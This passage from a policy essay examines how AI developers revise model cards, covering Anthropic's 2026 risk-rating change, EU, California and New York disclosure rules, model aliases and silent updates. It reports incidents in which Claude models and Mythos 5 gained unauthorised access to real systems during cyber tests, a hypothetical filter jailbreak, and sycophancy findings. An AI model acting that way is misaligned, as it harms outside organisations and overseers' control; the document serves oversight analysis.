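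A successor card lets the developer compare several models on the same test. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic compared four models on harmful requests. Sonnet 4.5 scored 99.29% and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, scored 98.22%. Sonnet 4's own card had reported 98.99%, but on a different test, so using that figure would have made the improvement look much smaller.

OpenAI's October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna includes a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged. This is a sensible way to reflect user complaints in a model card. If users report that a model invented a court case or a train timetable, the developer can check whether the next model does the same and keep the examples for testing later versions.

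If the test cases come from complaints about an older model, almost any new model will look better on them, just as rerunning only the 24 failed documents would make the invented office assistant look better than it is. To claim that the new model hallucinates less, the developer also needs to test a sample of ordinary conversations.

A successor card is also a poor way to reach people who keep using the old model. Anthropic, for example, left the training fix for Fable 5's regression on self-harm to later models. To find out what happened, a reader has to know that Fable 5.1 exists and read the self-harm section of its September card. In that card's summary, Anthropic describes its standard safety test results as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5 and doesn't mention self-harm. A company that had built a counselling app on Fable 5 might not open the new card.

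### The changed risk rating of August 2026

A developer can also change its mind about a risk without changing the model or finding an error in a test. Anthropic did this in August 2026, after several incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and another organisation's misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

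Later that summer, Anthropic found another incident of its own, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It was recorded in one of a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, which staff noticed while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the rating for misalignment (a model acting against what its developer and users want) in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months.

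Anthropic was cautious in changing its misalignment rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised the rating because it was less certain. Raising it seems right. The incidents happened without safeguards that ordinary users would encounter, so they don't show that the public products were breaking into computers. But they did show that models could reach real systems during a test without the testers noticing at the time, which gives a developer good reason to be less confident about what else it has ruled out.

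The table follows the wording that Anthropic used for alignment risk in 2026.

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview card | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the main text |
| 25 June | Corrected edition of the same card | Very low |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 card | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
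| 24 July | Opus 5 card | Very low for Fable 5, with no new concerns about Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Risk Report | Low |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | "Low rather than very low" |

The June entries could easily confuse readers. Anthropic corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary to match the main text. Seven weeks later, the company changed its overall rating to "low" for a different reason. Someone who has only the June edition sees the correction to a more reassuring rating but not the later change.

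Readers also can't easily tell how far the new rating applies to each older model. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models, but an overall rating of "low" may not fit every one. In June, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 as very low risk, partly in light of the more capable models in its range. Anthropic could reasonably keep or raise that rating, and it should tell deployers which it has done.

Anthropic's policy connects new cards to old reports by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis for any new model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic follows this pattern well in the Fable 5.1 card, where it gives the new rating in the summary, names the August report and explains why the rating changed. The process Anthropic describes in the Opus 4.8 card doesn't include adding notes to the cards of earlier models.

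Readers can miss small corrections as well as large ones when they are published in separate reports. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is a companion to that model's system card and has its own changelog. On 10 April, Anthropic clarified in the update that red teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. The test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than readers might have thought. None of these changelogs comes closer to a revision about adversarial testing, and the clarification isn't among the entries in the system card's changelog up to 8 April.

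### Reaching readers of the old card

A revision should reach people who rely on the old card and preserve what the developer originally published. The usual forms of revision do not meet both goals equally well.

| Form | Does a reader of the old card find out? | What happens to the original text? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit with a changelog | Yes, if they open the current copy | It disappears unless the entry quotes it or someone keeps the old edition |
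| Addendum | Only if the card links to it, or they search for it | It stays intact |
| Next model's card | Only if they follow the new model | It stays intact |
| Separate risk report | Only if the card links to it, or they follow the reports | It stays intact, even if the developer no longer agrees with it |

If a developer reports a weakness in Fable 5 only in the next model's card, the people who most need to know may miss it, because those still using Fable 5 have less reason than anyone to read about its replacement. A separate risk report has a similar problem, and its length makes the problem worse. Few deployers will read 186 pages to check whether a phrase in a card they read in June is still current.

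An edit with a changelog is the best way to inform readers, but it can damage the card's record of what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. If Anthropic simply replaced "very low" with "low" throughout the June card, later readers might think the company had the higher rating in mind when it released Fable 5. An outside researcher trying to judge whether the release was reasonable would have the wrong evidence.

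The solution is to add a dated note and leave the original sentence in place. For instance, a note next to the June rating could read: "14 August 2026: our overall rating is now low, because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. See the August Risk Report." Writing it would take a few minutes and wouldn't require repeating any tests. If Anthropic thought the new rating didn't apply to a particular model, the note could explain that instead.

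Anthropic has revised its model cards in at least two ways. In the first edition of the Opus 4.6 card, it promised a sabotage report that wasn't ready at launch. When the report came out, Anthropic left the promise in the text and added "Update 2/10/26" with a link. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic rewrote the description of the changed safeguards but kept its account of the welfare concerns that the original version had raised, and marked which version it was discussing. Neither addition made its card much longer.

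The January 2026 incident would suit the same treatment. It happened before the Opus 4.6 card came out, so it belongs to the period the card describes, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A short note could give the dates of the incident and its discovery, with a link to the full account. It would also make clear that the incident involved an early version of the model running without cyber safeguards, so that customers didn't think it had happened in the released product.

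A jailbreak that works on a whole family of models could require a developer to write a dozen notes. Instead, the developer could list the affected models on a single page and link to it from each card. OpenAI's cards on its Deployment Safety Hub are already sets of linked web pages, so adding a link there would be easier than revising a 200-page PDF. The shared page would still need its own dated history so that readers could see what changed and when.

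Too many notes could also make the important ones hard to find. Developers can avoid that by listing corrections that affect a safety result or rating under a separate heading. In the Fable 5 changelog, the corrected risk rating appears above a fix for a broken link, and the change to the safeguards comes after a switch from British to American spelling.

Long results belong in an addendum, and comparisons between models belong in the next card, because the developer can run the same tests on each model when preparing that card. A judgement about a whole range of models needs its own report. The old card only has to point to these documents, but it needs to do so for as long as people can use the model. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a changelog for the Model Report they give the EU AI Office, but a deployer may only see the public card.

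## When rules require an update

Developers revise most model cards voluntarily, but the law requires some revisions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require documents about the most powerful models, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws mainly address extreme risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so none would require the museum's developer to mention restaurant reviews.

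An invented case helps to compare them. A large Californian developer sells a model in all three places and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In the launch card, the developer reports that the filter stopped all 500 test attacks and gives this as the main reason the model was safe to release. On Monday 1 February 2027, an outside evaluator tells the developer about a new kind of conversation that gets past the filter in 12 of 40 attempts. The model and the filter have not changed since launch, and there is no sign that anyone has misused the weakness.

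| Rules | Must the developer revise anything? | Who would see the revision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, the Model Report, because its safety justification relied on the filter | The EU AI Office, and perhaps the public in summary |
| AI Act's documentation duties | Yes, the technical documentation | The AI Office, if it asks |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless the developer has promised to | The public, if there is such a promise |
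| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, unless the state regulator adds a rule | Depends on the rule |

### What the EU's Model Report contains

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

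A company can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do.

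Under Commitment 7 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains much that public model cards often omit. For each relevant evaluation, it describes the method and scoring and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It also compares the risks with and without safety mitigations and describes the limitations of those mitigations.

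Measure 7.2 matters most for later findings because it requires the developer to explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the invented model, a good condition would be "the filter stops fewer than 95% of attempts by people with no specialist training", because the AI Office could compare the evaluator's 12 successes in 40 attempts with that figure. "The filter becomes much less effective" would leave room for argument. The Code doesn't require numbers, so a developer that wants to avoid updates has a reason to write vague conditions.

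### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and computing power have changed materially, or will.
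- The way people use the model or build it into products has changed materially, or will.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have improved a lot or the original tests turn out to be a poor guide to real use.

The hypothetical finding fits the last of these, because the launch tests missed a kind of attack that works about 30% of the time. It would also fit the first if the developer had listed a suitable condition. Both grounds can apply even if the model hasn't changed, so the Code can require an update because of new information alone. An incident at a rival company can also trigger an update if that company's model is similar enough.

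A successful jailbreak doesn't always require an update. If the developer had justified the release by showing that the model knows too little biology to help an attacker, the same 12 successes would matter much less. The AI Office would have to judge whether they "materially" undermined that argument. Researchers have proposed replacing this sort of wording with triggers based on measurements.

The deadline is also loose. The developer should complete the update in "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must repeat the full risk assessment except for any parts that still hold. Measure 7.7 then allows five business days to share the result with the AI Office, counted from the day the update is "confirmed", meaning it has received the necessary approvals. If the developer in the invented case took two months and approved the update on 1 April, it would have until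 8 April to share it. The Code sets no maximum time for completing the update, though the AI Office might consider two months unreasonable for a weakness involving biological weapons.

A signatory can take up to 15 further business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must first provide an interim report with the safety justification and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

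For its most capable models, a signatory also has to provide an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

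In the invented case, the model hasn't changed, so the developer could probably rely on the first exception. The six-monthly update is therefore a poor safeguard against missing new findings about old models. If the developer wrongly decides in February that the weakness isn't material, it won't necessarily correct the mistake in August, when an update would otherwise be due.

Every update must include a changelog that describes how and why the report has changed, with a version number and date. This is stricter than the voluntary changelogs in public cards. The entry for the hypothetical finding would have to give the new way to bypass the filter as the reason for the update.

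### What reaches the public

That entry may have few readers outside the AI Office. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but signatories may remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

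The developer in the invented case could therefore send the AI Office a full account of the weakness and argue that publishing anything about it would help attackers. That might be true of the technique, but it's a weaker reason for the card to report 500 successful blocks without noting that a later test had a different result.

Outside evaluators can also publish their findings. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not train their models on the tests without the evaluators' express permission, which helps keep the tests useful for later versions.

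The same measure gives the evaluators some legal protection. A signatory promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use sensitive user data illegally;
- deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
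- use their findings as a threat;
- ignore the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is "exceptionally necessary". The evaluator in the invented case could normally publish on 15 March, more than three weeks before the AI Office received the updated report. But the weakness involves biological weapons, so the developer could argue that disclosure would materially increase the risk, which is the Code's example of a reason to wait longer. The measure doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement.

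The protection covers only independent evaluators to whom the developer gives access, so a hobbyist who discovers a jailbreak can't rely on it. Signing the Code is also voluntary, so evaluators have no such promise from companies that haven't signed.

### The AI Act's own duties

Some duties apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, that documentation must include a detailed description of how they carried out internal or external red teaming. Signatories must keep this kind of documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

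In the invented case, the developer should add the evaluator's result to its technical documentation even if it decides the Model Report doesn't need to change. Nobody else would learn of the result unless the AI Office asked.

Article 53 also requires documentation for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations. This is the closest the EU rules come to a duty to inform deployers. However, the Act's minimum list for this documentation includes items such as acceptable uses, file formats and technical requirements, but doesn't include red-team results.

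### EU enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Detailed rules for evaluations and fines, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

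The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, so a deployer can now report a developer it suspects of hiding a weakness.

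The first dispute involves the incidents of summer 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), summarising that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has confirmed that requests went to developers of the most advanced models, but did not name the developers. She also confirmed that the questions cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

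Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, a developer may have no duty under the Act to report what a model did in a pre-release test, even if the model broke into a real company's systems. This argument wouldn't help the developer in the invented case, whose model is already on the market, but it could affect many of the findings developers make while still writing a card.

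The AI Office also needs enough people to check what developers send. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lawfare cites a later report by Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough staff, the AI Office may not notice that a justification written at launch no longer holds.

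### California's transparency report

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

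The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that includes all this in a model card or system card doesn't need a separate report.

On a plain reading, the invented finding doesn't trigger a new report, because the model is neither new nor modified. Other parts of SB 53 support this reading. Large developers must review their frontier AI framework, the document that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no similar schedule for transparency reports, which suggests that the legislature left one out deliberately.

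Giving a new customer access to a model does not by itself trigger SB 53's reporting duty, which applies only to new or substantially modified models. This holds even though the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a definition that could cover each new customer.

The developer's own framework could still require an update. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model is "substantially modified enough" for a new report, and to follow that framework. If a developer promises in its framework to revise the card after a serious finding, breaking that promise would violate the law. The developer could later withdraw the promise but would have to explain why publicly.

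### Can an old card become misleading?

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about their compliance with their own framework either. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

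The launch card in the invented case passes this test on the day of publication. The filter had stopped all 500 attacks, and the developer had no reason to expect the new kind of conversation. It's less clear whether the card still passes after 1 February. The developer could argue that it made the statement only once, at launch. A prosecutor could reply that a company keeps making a statement for as long as it presents the card as a current description of a product it sells.

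The developer's interpretation seems more natural, since SB 53 bans making misleading statements and doesn't mention correcting old ones. Even for critical safety incidents, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. The ban probably doesn't force the developer to say anything after the finding, but it does limit new statements. If the sales team writes in March that the filter "stops all known attacks", or the developer repeats the claim in the next model's card, the developer can hardly argue that it acted in good faith.

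Leaving the card unchanged still carries some legal risk, most of which a dated note would remove. The financial risk is modest. Under Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that meets the $500 million threshold.

### Redactions and incident reports

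If the developer revises the card, it may want to withhold the technique. SB 53 allows redactions in the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

For the invented finding, a sentence such as "We have withheld the method because it could help people build weapons" would probably be enough. But the rule doesn't help readers discover a finding that the developer never wrote into the document, because leaving it out isn't a redaction.

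SB 53 deals with actual emergencies separately. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
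- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

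A filter bypass that nobody has misused is none of these. Break-ins like the three Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would probably not qualify either, unless they led to injuries or enormous damage. The EU Code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

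Neither set of rules requires incident reports to appear in the model card. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and combined information about them, once a year from 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's SB 53, after Hochul objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Another law firm, Davis Polk, describes two tiers of duties, as in California, which include disclosures, published risk-management documents and incident reports.

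Given that alignment, New York's law would probably apply to the hypothetical finding in much the same way. The main uncertainty is how the state's Department of Financial Services will use the broad power the amended law gives it to make and enforce rules. The department could clarify when a new finding makes an old disclosure inadequate, which SB 53 leaves open.

### When the developer fixes the weakness

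Fixing a weakness can create a reporting duty that finding it did not. If the developer in the invented case retrains the model to refuse the new kind of conversation, the result might count as "substantially modified" under the developer's framework, and California would then require a new transparency report when the developer releases it. If the developer only adjusts the filter, the model stays the same and a new report is probably not required. The public may therefore learn less about a quick repair than about a thorough one, and nothing if the developer leaves the weakness in place.

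The EU Code takes safeguards into account, since two versions of a model can differ in their mitigations alone. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the developer has to finish the new risk assessment and Model Report before releasing the change. Making a filter stricter shouldn't undermine the safety justification, so this rule needn't delay an urgent fix. Loosening a filter is more likely to require an update first. Anthropic may have to consider whether loosening safeguards on Opus 5.5 would require one, because it has described the model's wide safety margin against cyber jailbreaks as temporary.

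## Linking the card to the model that users reach

Suppose the museum's developer reports its March test accurately in the card and then retrains the model in June. The museum's website requests the model by a general name, "museum-guide", so visitors start talking to the new version the same day. The card still describes the March version accurately, but a manager who reads it in July learns about a model that visitors can no longer reach.

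The name "museum-guide" is an alias, which can point to different snapshots over time. Developers offer aliases so that customers get improvements without changing their code, which many customers want. However, the card covers only the snapshots that somebody tested.

### The deepseek-chat alias

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind its alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades between May 2024 and December 2025, two of them a week apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the alias on 24 July. A company that wrote deepseek-chat into its software in May 2024 and never changed the code would have used eleven models in about two years.

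A name that includes a version number can also refer to different models over time. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026. On 31 July it redid the model's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes behaviour such as refusals, and served the result under the same name. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

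DeepSeek announced all of these changes, so an attentive customer would have known about them. But the entries give scores for tasks such as coding and mathematics, with no refusal rates or attack success rates. A deployer that had tested V4-Flash for prompt injection in June would have known to test again in August, but not whether to expect a better or worse result.

### Filters, system prompts and routing

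Even when a user requests a fixed snapshot, the system around the weights can still change. In DeepSeek's own app, a safety component works alongside the model. Since 13 November 2026, companies that use the API can switch on a parameter that makes the service review inputs and outputs and return a refusal marker when it finds a risk.

System prompts can change just as easily. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

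According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a router in ChatGPT decides whether a fast model or a slower "thinking" model answers each message, and smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. Someone who asks the same question twice in one day may therefore reach different models, and the share of messages each model answers can change over the months even if OpenAI doesn't change the models themselves.

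In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these layers. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching APIs, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat interfaces than through the APIs.

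The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the chat interface than through the API. The test's prompts come from posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, each paired with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the poster in both versions is flattering them.

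Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat results by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover only five systems.) The companies don't disclose which snapshot runs behind the chat interface, so some of the difference may come from the weights. Readers of a model card can't tell which snapshot they are using in the chat interface either.

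A model can be less safe through the API than in the chat interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller and were reversed, with more negative behaviour in the chat interface. A counselling service that tried out ChatGPT-4o in a browser and then built its product on the API would have got a model that referred users to help far less often.

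### The same model from different hosts

Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, and their versions differ. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The abstract gives a maximum gap of 12.5 points, but the detailed results support only 9.5.

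Much of the gap came from quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The six services that used a lower-precision format averaged nine points below the other thirteen. That is only about three of the competition's 30 problems, so one service's score would be weak evidence, but the pattern across six is stronger. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether lower precision also weakens refusals. Until someone does, a deployer shouldn't assume that the safety results in OpenAI's card hold for every service that uses the model's name.

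Customers often can't find out which version of a model they are using. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing language models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it. The paper adds that the platform can't verify whether a response from a proprietary API comes from the model alone or also involves additional processing and routing.

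Hosts can also change the safeguards. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. It also found that some hosts kept offering models after their developers had stopped supporting them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was 11 months.

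This leaves nobody clearly responsible for the card. If a tester had found a new jailbreak for Claude 3 Haiku in June, Anthropic would have had little reason to update the card of a model it no longer sold, but Amazon's customers would have needed the warning. People do keep using old models. Li, He and colleagues (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026) analysed requests made through the AI Ping service in late 2025 and found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B was still in use after its developer had released newer ones.

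### The silent-updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users' experience and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on how well outsiders can follow such changes. The 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and versions, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. Most answers earn zero or one point, but some, such as the number of days' notice before a model's retirement, earn up to three, for a maximum total of 37.

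One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source and a quotation. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence received similar scores. This is weaker than independent scoring by two people, because the co-author started from the first person's answers. But where all nine developers scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more trustworthy than most of the other scores.

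The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8, though a waiting list for part of Meta's API limited what the rater could check. Cohere scored 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to it.

The total scores are less informative than the individual answers, because a developer gets as much credit for a machine-readable changelog as for naming the snapshot it tested.

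| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Record changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the evaluated snapshot | 1 of 9 |
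| Disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Let an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Tie the usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The count for behaviour changes is uncertain because the paper gives it as "four of nine" in words and as 3/9 in the code beside them. Each developer's scores are in a dataset that accompanies the paper. Either count supports the conclusion that developers announce launches far more reliably than changes to models already in use.

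Anthropic is the only developer that names the evaluated snapshot. Its API identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, and according to its card for Opus 4.7, the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this a partial success, because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is sensible for a worst-case estimate, but those figures may not describe the model customers use.

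The zero for outside confirmation depends on a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall define success as tracing an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot, using only public information. Anthropic arguably meets that definition. But in the scoring, Abraham and Bucknall also required a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the response match those evaluated, which no developer offers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the developer, but the zero is not evidence that any developer tested one model and served another, and Abraham and Bucknall are careful not to suggest that it is.

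A separate set of four questions applied to the seven hosts. Six of them earned three points, and Fireworks AI earned two. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of the models it serves. Since one company publishes this, the others probably could too.

### Tracing a GPT-5 score

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several versions of the model, including those labeled gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. An auditor who wants to repeat one of those tests through the API would find a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which label it belongs to.

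The auditor could infer that the snapshot is probably gpt-5-thinking as first released, because OpenAI states in the card that the API gives direct access to the thinking models, and the date in the identifier is the day GPT-5 came out. The fast model in ChatGPT, gpt-5-main, is harder to trace. OpenAI doesn't disclose which snapshot ChatGPT uses, and it had already updated the default model by 3 October 2025.

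If the repeated test gives a different score, the auditor can't tell whether the snapshot was the wrong one, OpenAI used a different system prompt or filter, or the original score was wrong. The usage policy doesn't help, because it applies to OpenAI's whole service and the auditor can't tell which revision was in force during the test. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a column of API identifiers to its results.

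Readers who rely on an identifier still have to trust the developer. The host Replicate offers the strongest alternative in the study. It labels each deployed version with a content hash, a digital fingerprint of the version's files. ConductAtlas publishes similar fingerprints for model cards. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records the hash during a test can request the same version a year later.

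Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far when they conclude that the evaluator can verify that the served version is "bit-identical" to the tested one. The customer receives a hash from Replicate but can't see which files Replicate's computers are running. The hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so a filter elsewhere in the system could change without affecting it. Even so, a host that swapped the files but kept the old hash would be making a specific false claim, which it wouldn't be if it changed the model behind a vague name.

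Developers of closed models could adopt a similar system without publishing their weights. The API could return a configuration number that changes whenever the developer alters the snapshot, system prompt, filters or routing rules. The card could then list the configuration numbers to which each result applies.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed change without the provider's help. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to do it. They send the single letter "x" to a model and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which measure how strongly the model favours each one. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, partly because of other requests that the computer is processing at the same time, so the method compares averages:

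S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens returned, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two sets of samples. In controlled tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives tested.

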